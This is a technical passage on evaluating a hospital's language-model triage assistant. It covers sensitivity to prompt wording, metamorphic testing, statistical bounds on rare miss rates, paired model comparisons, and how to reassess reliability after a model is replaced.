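Prompt sensitivity is the change in an output or score when somebody rewords or reformats the input without changing its meaning. Training tends to bring the scores for similar sentences close together, because people use such sentences in similar contexts, but it does not make them equal. A triage assistant should still respond to wording that changes the meaning, since "crushing" chest pain and "sore" chest pain may have different causes.

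### Who changes the wording

The model receives one long text, written partly by the hospital and partly by the patient. Either part can vary without changing in meaning.

| Kind of change | In the hospital's part | In the patient's part |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation and layout | A colon or a line break after "Message" | No full stops, or everything in capitals |
| Paraphrase | "Decide whether" or "Determine if" | "Dizzy" or "light-headed" |
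| Order | "Urgent" listed before or after "routine"; the order of retrieved guidelines | The main symptom in the first sentence or the fourth |
| Irrelevant text | A polite opening to the instructions | A complaint about the car park |
| Language and spelling | Instructions in English or Polish | Typing errors, or a message in Polish |

The hospital can store its own part of the prompt as a template and leave it unchanged. Differences between templates then matter only when somebody edits the prompt or moves it to a model it was not tuned for. The hospital cannot control how patients write, so it has to test the assistant on messages that vary as much as theirs do.

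### Mean, spread and worst case

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined a simple measure. If $A(w)$ is the model's accuracy with wording $w$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_w A(w) - \min_w A(w).$$

If the best of ten templates gets 92% of messages right and the worst gets 84%, the spread is 8 percentage points. Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different spreads. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes a sensitivity index, notes that model announcements often leave out the spread.

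The spread in accuracy across templates can be zero even when individual answers change. Suppose three templates each get 90 of 100 messages right, but each fails on a different ten. The mean is 90% and the spread is zero, yet only 70 messages get the right answer under all three templates. The worst-case accuracy per message, which counts a message only if every template gets it right, is therefore 70%.

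Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, capture such changes by splitting the variance of the right and wrong results into two parts. If $\bar{y}_i$ is the share of wordings under which the model gets item $i$ right, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar{y}_i)}_{\text{difficulty of the item}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\big[\bar{y}_i(1-\bar{y}_i)\big]}_{\text{wording}}.$$

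In the example, the total variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The 30 messages that succeed under two of three templates contribute $0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.067$. Wording therefore accounts for 74% of the variance, even though the spread is zero.

A model's score can vary widely with the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and 45 points more with its best. The paper also reports that training models to follow instructions raises their mean score but leaves most of their sensitivity to the prompt.

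Rewording a prompt can also change the kind of errors a model makes without changing its accuracy. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested small models that had to approve or escalate. Neutral rewordings of the developer's prompt moved one model's rate of dangerous approvals from 1.2% to 100%. The model escalated almost everything under one wording and approved everything under another, but its balanced accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than chance. This is an extreme case, because the model has only 0.6 billion parameters. A larger model could still shift between missed emergencies and false alarms without the change showing in its average accuracy.

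The hospital's claimed miss rate is an average over wordings, weighted by how often patients use each one. If the hospital also wants to protect each individual patient, the worst case matters too. People tend to keep writing in the same way, so a patient whose style the model handles badly may get another wrong answer if she writes again.

### Formatting experiments on the models of 2023

Sclar and colleagues studied the prompt changes that should matter least. They wrote a small grammar of prompt formats that differ in capitalization, separators (such as a colon), spacing between fields and numbering style. The words of each label, such as "Passage" or "Answer", stay the same, so all the formats for a task have the same meaning.

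One study applied ten random prompt formats to each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points. The largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. In a larger search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. An algorithm kept the average cost of that search below $10 per task by concentrating test runs on the formats that looked best or worst. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction training did not eliminate the spread.

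A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. A hospital that compares two models in only one format may therefore choose the one that happens to suit that format.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

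Sclar and colleagues mainly scored answers by checking which permitted option the model assigned the highest probability. Other researchers search the model's text for an exact string. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that such rigid methods greatly exaggerate prompt sensitivity. For example, a scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote out the option instead of giving its letter.

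One study ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and compared rigid scoring with a model judge, a language model that received the question, the correct answer and the response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For the four open-weight models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates also rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

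A better scoring program can achieve the same without a model judge. On a mathematics benchmark where the scoring software recognised equivalent expressions, the rigid method was about as stable as the judge. The argument is convincing for average scores on these benchmarks, and it raises doubt about how much of the 76-point spread reflected a loss of ability.

Even allowing for the objection, individual answers change between templates. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was identical across the templates for 73% of the questions, so for the other 27% at least one template gave a different result. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. They present these results as evidence of stability, which is fair for a benchmark average but not for the patient who sent one of the affected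 messages. Each template produced only one answer per question, so some of the disagreement may come from ordinary variation between runs.

A format error that could fairly be ignored in a benchmark can be a real failure in an application. If a change of wording makes the model answer in a format that the hospital's portal cannot read, the hospital has to count that answer as a failure, even if its content is correct.

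Vague prompts can also exaggerate a model's sensitivity to wording. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared minimal prompts, which contain no instruction, with prompts that state the task and the permitted labels. With the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the clearer prompts raised mean accuracy from 44% to 57% and reduced the standard deviation across ten prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6. On a news classification task, however, the clearer prompts sometimes did worse when the researchers scored by probabilities. Adding two worked examples per label often helped further.

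These were small Llama models, but *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after analysing 132,000 prompt variations. Prompts with higher average performance were also more stable, particularly if they used specialist terms and stated the required action explicitly. The hospital should therefore define "urgent" in clinical terms and list the permitted answers before it measures sensitivity. Otherwise it may measure the sensitivity of a poor prompt that it would never deploy.

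### Newer models and agents

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on altered versions of standard benchmarks. The table shows the drop in score, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. "Padding" means extra characters around the prompt, such as quotation marks or line breaks. "Added text" includes personas and emotional phrases.

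| Model | Typing errors, spacing, missing words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding harmed the two commercial models much less than the open-weight ones, and a developer can keep it constant. Errors within words, which come from users, remained a problem for every model. This comparison did not include the order of multiple-choice options, but Romanou and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the options lowered scores on MMLU.

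The small losses from paraphrase may understate the effect of rewording, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewording may standardise the language and make a question easier. A hospital that asks a language model for variations of its test messages could therefore get tidier messages than patients send.

Wording accounted for an estimated half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. These estimates are upper limits because each test ran only once, so they include variation between runs. The models also had to answer with a letter, so some losses could reflect the answer format. Having Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss from three kinds of word-level error only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

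Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, including some built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" They divided the agents' accuracy on the rewritten tasks by their accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. They also made 20% of tool calls fail, for example by simulating a timeout.

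Most models performed well with the broken tools, so the wide differences between them appeared mainly in the rewording test, where the newest models did modestly better. The measure compares averages, so new failures and new successes can cancel out. A rewritten task can also be easier than the original. For example, one published rewording of the Eiffel Tower question names Paris, which removes a step of the problem.

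Careful rewording sometimes has no measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour in the rain. The study discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, leaving 262 pairs of prompts. None of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift in its average choices. This result covers only these rewrites, and answers to individual prompts may still have changed.

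### Patients' words in triage tests

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence to the hospital's case. They changed the tone or the patient's gender in clinical cases and asked five models whether the patient could manage at home, needed an appointment, or needed a test or referral. Ten physicians judged a large share of the cases, and none saw two versions of the same one. The researchers asked each model three times and took the majority answer, which reduces variation between runs.

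On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians. When GPT-4o rewrote the messages in a more colourful tone, its own accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9 points.

Rewriting a case can change its clinical content as well as its style. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) made similar changes by telling a model to make a patient sound more unsure, and a doctor might reasonably treat an unsure patient differently. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of change, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. Choosing cases where the physicians' decision was stable somewhat favors the physicians in this comparison, but the models still lost points. None of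 the five models is a current frontier model.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. For the hospital, that would mean extra false alarms as well as misses.

Other people's comments can shift the advice in the opposite direction. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases under 16 conditions each. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases changed significantly, usually towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. A relative's opinion is sometimes relevant, so the hospital's clinicians would have to decide when it should affect the flag.

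The position of a symptom may matter too. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Evidence that came after the patient's opening complaint did not improve the models' triage. If the hospital's model behaves similarly, a message that begins with a request for a repeat prescription and mentions chest pain in the fourth sentence is riskier than one that begins with the pain.

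Leaving information out of a message is a different problem from rewording it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used clinically complete messages written by a language model, and the chatbots underestimated the urgency in 5.5% of emergency trials. On the same benchmark, OpenEvidence, a medical AI product, underestimated it in 25% of trials when the emergency prompts described only symptoms, but in none when they included objective clinical data. The hospital also needs to test incomplete messages, but it should not count them as rewordings of complete ones.

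### Metamorphic testing

A clinician's label for a message also applies to any rewording with the same meaning, but clinicians have labelled only a small part of the hospital's messages. Metamorphic testing can also use the unlabelled messages, because it checks how two outputs relate instead of whether either is correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the method to Chen, who proposed it for programs whose correct output is unknown or hard to determine.

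A metamorphic relation has the form

$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1,x_2) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the assistant, $x_1$ is an existing message and $x_2$ is an altered copy. If $x_2$ only rewords $x_1$, both should receive the same flag. The tester runs both messages through the assistant and reports any difference. Other relations allow a change in only one direction. For example, adding "and now I can't breathe" to a message should never make its flag less urgent. The hospital can reuse these relations as release tests.

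*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in 561,267 tests. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation. The rate was 10% for changed capitals, 11% for an added random sentence, 16% for translating the text into another language and back, 17% for paraphrase and 21% for typing errors.

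Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and judged about 60% to be genuine faults. In some of the rest, the alteration had changed the meaning too much, or too little where the relation required a change. One relation left the input unaltered, and the two outputs still disagreed in 10% of tests. The mix of tests differed between relations, so this figure can't simply be subtracted from the other relations' figures. As in a comparison of two models, the hospital should first run the original message several times.

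The method also misses consistent errors. In about 27% of the tests, the outputs satisfied the relation even though the original answer was wrong. For example, an assistant that answers "routine" to every description of a heart attack would pass every rewording test. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, so a labelled test of the original alone would have missed the fault. The hospital therefore needs both labelled tests and tests of relations.

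### An urgent case in five wordings

Suppose the hospital takes one labelled message and writes four variations of it. A clinician confirms that all five are equally urgent. The assistant runs in repeatable mode.

| Message | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| I have had chest pain for an hour. It spreads to my left arm and I am sweating. | Original | Urgent |
| chest pain 1 hr, spreads to left arm, swetting | Spelling and layout | Urgent |
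| My chest has been hurting for an hour, the pain runs into my left arm and I'm sweaty. | Paraphrase | Urgent |
| I am sweating. I have had chest pain for an hour and it spreads to my left arm. | Order | Urgent |
| The car park was full again today. I have had chest pain for an hour. It spreads to my left arm and I am sweating. | Irrelevant text | Routine |

The last answer violates the relation, and the label shows that it is also a missed emergency. Now suppose that the hospital does the same for 1,000 urgent cases:

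| Number of cases | Original missed | Rewordings missed in each case | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | No | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 30 | No | 1 of 4 | 30 |
| 10 | No | 2 of 4 | 20 |

The test of the originals shows no misses. If patients use the five wordings equally often, the actual miss rate is 50 in 5,000, or 10 per 1,000, which is ten times the hospital's limit. Repeating the original test would again show no misses.

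Testing one wording per case gives an unbiased average if the wording is chosen at random. If the hospital had picked one of the five wordings at random for each case, it would have expected about ten misses in 1,000 messages, which is the correct rate. The original wordings gave a better result because staff wrote them tidily and then adjusted the prompt until every one passed. Even a random test would have made it look as if only about ten cases were difficult, when 40 cases each have at least one wording that the assistant misses.

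The hospital should take its variations from real messages where possible. It should report both the miss rate, weighted by how often patients use each kind of wording, and the number of cases where the system missed at least one wording. The 5,000 results come from only 1,000 cases, so the error bars have to allow for the similarity between wordings of the same case.

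## How many test runs a reliability claim needs

The hospital claims, with 95% confidence, that its assistant misses fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000. To support this by testing, it needs enough messages that an assistant over the limit would probably miss at least one. Suppose the true miss rate is $p$ and the hospital draws $n$ urgent messages independently from real use. The probability of seeing no miss is $(1-p)^n$. For an assistant right at the limit, that probability must be at most 5%:

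$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

If the hospital receives 500 messages a day and 2% are urgent, it would collect 3,000 urgent messages in 300 days and 300,000 in 82 years. Vendors often retire a snapshot after one to two years, so even the smaller test could take most of the model's working life if the hospital had no old messages to use. If it did, clinicians would still have to read about 150,000 of them to find 3,000 urgent ones.

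### What one miss does to the bound

If the hospital decides beforehand to accept one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05.$$

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this raises the required number of messages from about 3,000 to 4,740. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method gives exact limits for any number of failures. The last column of the table shows how often an assistant would pass if its true miss rate were 0.5 per 1,000, half the claimed limit.

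| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed | Chance that the better assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The shortest test protects patients as well as the longest one, but it rejects most assistants that meet the limit. A hospital that chooses it should expect its assistant to fail unless the assistant is far better than the limit requires.

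If the hospital plans for no misses and finds one in 3,000 messages, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 1.6 per 1,000, and the claim fails. The hospital can't then continue to 4,740 messages and apply the second row, because an assistant whose true miss rate is exactly at the claimed limit would have two chances to pass and would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The hospital has to choose the number of messages and the permitted misses before it sees any results, or use a statistical method designed for repeated looks at the data.

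### Repeated runs and related messages

Labelled messages are scarce and model calls are cheap, so the hospital might run 300 messages ten times each and count 3,000 tests. Suppose the assistant always misses one kind of urgent message, which makes up 1% of the total, and never misses the rest. A random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of containing none of that kind, and rerunning the same messages does not change this. The 3,000 successes would therefore support a limit of only 1 in 100.

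If every message had the same small chance of a miss on each run, repeated runs would be as informative as runs on new messages. The hospital cannot know beforehand whether this is true, so it should calculate the bound from the number of messages, not the number of runs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Let $x_i$ be the model's long-run success rate on item $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance between runs of that item. With $n$ items and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

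$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

Extra runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each item twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. By the same formula, ten runs of 300 items give the same variance as one run of 750 items.

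Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. He gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's success rates are spread evenly between one third and 1. With sampling, the model averages 67%. Greedy decoding makes the test repeatable but changes what it measures. Every item the model usually gets right becomes a certain success and every other item a certain failure, so the average rises to 75%.

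Different items can also be related. The benchmark DROP, for example, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall average, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

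On DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one of 0.44. On MGSM, which contains ten versions each of 250 mathematics problems, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

In the previous section's test, the hospital ran 1,000 cases in five wordings each and found 50 misses in 5,000 results. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.4 misses per 1,000 results, and the clustered formula gives 1.6. The difference is small because the misses were scattered over 40 cases. If the same 50 misses had come from ten cases that failed in all five wordings, the clustered standard error would have been 3.1 per 1,000.

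Standard errors are less useful when failures are very rare. If the hospital sees no misses, both formulas give a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests that the assistant never fails. The exact bound avoids this mistake, but it assumes independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops cautious confidence bounds for assessors who doubt that assumption.

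### When every attempt has to succeed

Some users need a system to succeed every time, and an average success rate tells them little about that. The measure pass^k is the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, while pass@k is the probability that at least one does. For a task with success rate $p$ and independent attempts,

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

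At a success rate of 90%, the probability that eight attempts all succeed is 43%, and the probability that at least one does is 99.999999%. The second number matters to a programmer who can generate eight solutions, test them and keep one that works. It would be misleading for the hospital, because a nurse who sees eight different flags cannot quickly tell which is right.

For a set of tasks, the average of $p^k$ is not the same as the $k$-th power of the average $p$. These three invented systems all have an average success rate of 90%:

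| Success rates on the tasks | Average of $p^8$ | Eighth power of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 58% | 43% |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 43% |

Raising success rates to the eighth power reduces middling rates much more than high ones, so the average of $p^8$ is greater when the failures are concentrated in a few tasks. The middle column gives the probability, averaged over messages, that the assistant flags a message every time if a patient sends it eight times. The last column gives the probability that it flags all eight messages if eight patients send unrelated ones, and this is the same for all three systems.

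Raising the success rate observed in a few runs to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If a message succeeds on nine of ten runs, this method gives 0.9^8, or 43%, for eight attempts. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of eight runs that contain no failure, which here is 9 of 45, or 20%.

### Reliability and capability in agents

Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap between pass@k and pass^k when they tested 15 models as agents. The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranged from GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) to mid-2026 releases. The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, and examined whether these improve along with capability.

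| Dimension | What it covers | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, sequence of actions and cost over repeated runs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Most models do well on the first two; modest gains on the third |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the results | More realistic confidence on average; mixed success at singling out wrong answers |
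| Safety | Breaches of set rules, and how serious they are | Markedly fewer breaches |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, while a combined score for the first three dimensions rose only slightly. That score improved moderately on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and barely on GAIA, whose general research tasks leave an agent more freedom. On repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

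Progress in capability would solve the problem if it produced a perfectly accurate model, because such a model would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current models are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks. Until then, of two models with 90% accuracy, one may fail on the same identifiable tenth of tasks, which an engineer can route to a person, while the other fails on a different tenth each time.

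The evidence for the trend is suggestive but limited, and a language model graded the safety of the runs. The researchers removed 24 airline tasks with errors from τ-bench, which left 26. Even an agent that broke no rule on 26 independent tasks could, by the zero-failure bound, have a true violation rate as high as 11%. The errors had also distorted the predictability scores, which improved on the corrected set, because an agent that solved a task and said it was confident had looked overconfident wherever the answer key was wrong.

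### Telling a worse version from a better one

A comparison of two versions takes more data than many developers expect. Suppose the old model sorts 95% of messages correctly and a new one sorts 93%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it tests each model on a separate random sample, the number of messages per model is

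$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.95\times0.05+0.93\times0.07\big)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The required number of messages grows with the inverse square of the drop to be detected, so detecting a 1-point drop takes roughly four times as many messages as detecting a 2-point drop.

Running both models on the same messages usually reduces the number, because some messages are easy for both models and some are hard for both. McNemar's test uses only the messages on which the models disagree. If $b$ messages are newly wrong (negative flips) and $c$ are newly right, the test statistic is

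$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

If neither model is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the hospital's earlier comparison of 1,000 messages, accuracy rose from 90% to 92%, with 30 messages newly wrong and 50 newly right. The statistic is $20^2/80 = 5$, which is good evidence of an improvement. If the two accuracies had come from separate samples, the difference would have been only 1.6 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

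For the drop from 95% to 93%, suppose 3% of messages become wrong and 1% become right. A paired test then needs about 780 messages instead of two samples of 2,200. If the two models' errors were unrelated, 11.3% of messages would change and the paired test would need about 2,200. The reduction in sample size therefore depends on how similar the models' mistakes are, which the hospital can estimate from a small trial.

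When there are few disagreements, an exact version called the sign test is safer than the formula. It treats the disagreements as coin tosses and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a study of agents that reuse their benchmarks, points out that this test can sometimes show that a change is an improvement even when there is too little data to put a positive lower limit on the size of the improvement.

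Repeated runs help here too, as long as the hospital averages the results for each message before comparing. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Comparing very low miss rates still takes many test messages. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 misses per 1,000 with separate samples, the hospital would need about 23,500 urgent messages for each model. A paired test would need about 7,850 even in the most favourable case, where every change is a new miss. A test set of ordinary size that can detect a 2-point drop in sorting accuracy could therefore easily fail to show that the assistant misses twice as many emergencies.

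### Failure rates too low to test

At lower failure rates the required amount of testing soon becomes impossible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss requirements as strict as the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a distribution of belief about the failure rate, and updates it with evidence. For an observer who begins with no opinion and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that another $t$ hours will pass without one is

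$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore 50%. A 50% chance of surviving the next billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Similarly, if the hospital considers every miss rate equally likely before testing and then sees 3,000 successes, it should put the chance of a miss among the next 3,000 urgent messages at 50%.

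An observer with a stronger prior belief in the system's reliability needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that prior. In one of the paper's examples, the system must run for a median of a million hours before its first failure, but the test lasts only 1,000 hours, so the observer must more or less believe that the system meets the requirement before testing begins. A good record with earlier products gives only limited support for that belief. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should put its chance of succeeding again at 11/12, or about 92%.

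Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion from classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year. They calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They also examine reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures engineers find and repair. When they applied such a model to six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Easily triggered faults appear early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

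Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The triage assistant qualifies because it handles ten urgent messages a day and can answer in seconds. The hospital would have enough computing time to run 300,000 tests. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also decide whether each answer is right, and this is the hospital's main obstacle. A language model could write and label 300,000 messages cheaply, but the result would then depend on those messages resembling what patients write.

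Statistical testing is still useful for modest claims. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it does not depend on nearly perfect software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that never assumed a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however well it had performed in tests. A hospital that needs a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would likewise have to rely partly on safeguards outside the model.

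### What old results support after an update

When the vendor retires the model, the hospital can no longer run the configuration that produced its 3,000 successes. To apply the zero-failure bound to the new model, the hospital has to start counting from zero. Adding the old successes to the new ones would assume that both models have the same miss rate, which the new tests are meant to check.

Engineers in other fields often rely on a weaker assumption, that the replacement is no worse than the original. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much this assumption is worth. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks assessors only for beliefs that they can defend and then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the failure probabilities of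 the old and new systems, and let $c$ be the assessor's confidence that $p_B \le p_A$. If the assessor knows $p_A$ exactly but has not yet tested the new system, the expected failure probability can be as high as

$$\mathbb{E}[p_B] \le 1-(1-p_A)\,c.$$

If $p_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and the assessor is 90% confident that the new model is no worse, the bound is 10%, a hundred times the old rate. Almost all of it comes from the remaining 10% of doubt, because the assessor has set no limit on how much worse the new model could be. Complete confidence would only lower the bound to the old rate.

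A few failure-free tests of the new system greatly reduce its worst-case expected failure rate. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The second column shows the new system's worst-case expected failure rate after failure-free tests. For comparison, the last column shows the expected rate for an assessor who ignores the old system and starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely.

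| New tests, all successful | With the old evidence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 per 1,000 | 83 per 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 per 1,000 | 1.00 per 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 per 1,000 | 0.10 per 1,000 |

The old evidence is most valuable when the hospital has had time for only a few new tests. The second column never falls below 1 per 1,000, because the assessor has stated no belief that either system is better than that, and the method uses the worst case. The last column looks better after 10,000 tests only because its prior is less cautious. All of these are expected rates, which are weaker than the 95% bound in the hospital's claim. They could support a temporary decision but could not replace the full test. The limit of 1 per 1,000 disappears if the assessor can defend some probability that both systems are perfect. An assessor may be able to do that for a small program that engineers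 have verified, but hardly for a language model that has already missed messages.

Littlewood and colleagues show that taking the hospital's belief about the old model as the prior for a new one can be too optimistic, even when the new model is certainly better. Suppose the old model's miss rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the hospital uses this as the prior for the new model, 1,000 successes practically rule out the higher rate and leave an expected rate of about 1 in 10,000. But suppose the update would have improved a 1-in-100 model to 1 in 1,000 and left a 1-in-10,000 model unchanged. A 1-in-1,000 model passes all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, whereas a 1-in-100 model would almost never do so. The tests therefore cannot rule out the 1-in-1,000 rate, and the expected rate after 1,000 successes is 3.6 in 10,000.

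The assumption that the new model is no worse also needs evidence. A higher average on the vendor's benchmarks provides little, because the hospital's claim concerns rare misses on its own urgent messages. Littlewood and Strigini describe an engineering tradition of building trust through small improvements, each kept in service long enough to establish a record. They warn that this works only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways, and that a repair can make software less reliable by an unknown amount. A faster medication lookup might qualify as such a small change if it returns the same data. New weights affect the calculation behind every answer, so the hospital has no unchanged part on which to base its argument.

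Failures in service also count as evidence if the hospital records them in enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends the conservative method to systems that have failed. An assessor who does not know which kinds of failure occurred has to calculate the confidence for every possibility and use the lowest. A log that records only that the assistant missed two messages therefore supports a weaker claim than one that shows the first miss was a timeout and the second a wrong judgement.

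## Regression testing when outputs vary

A team runs a regression test after changing a system to find what the change broke. In ordinary software, the simplest kind compares the new output with a saved copy of the old one, character by character. Any difference fails the test, and somebody investigates.

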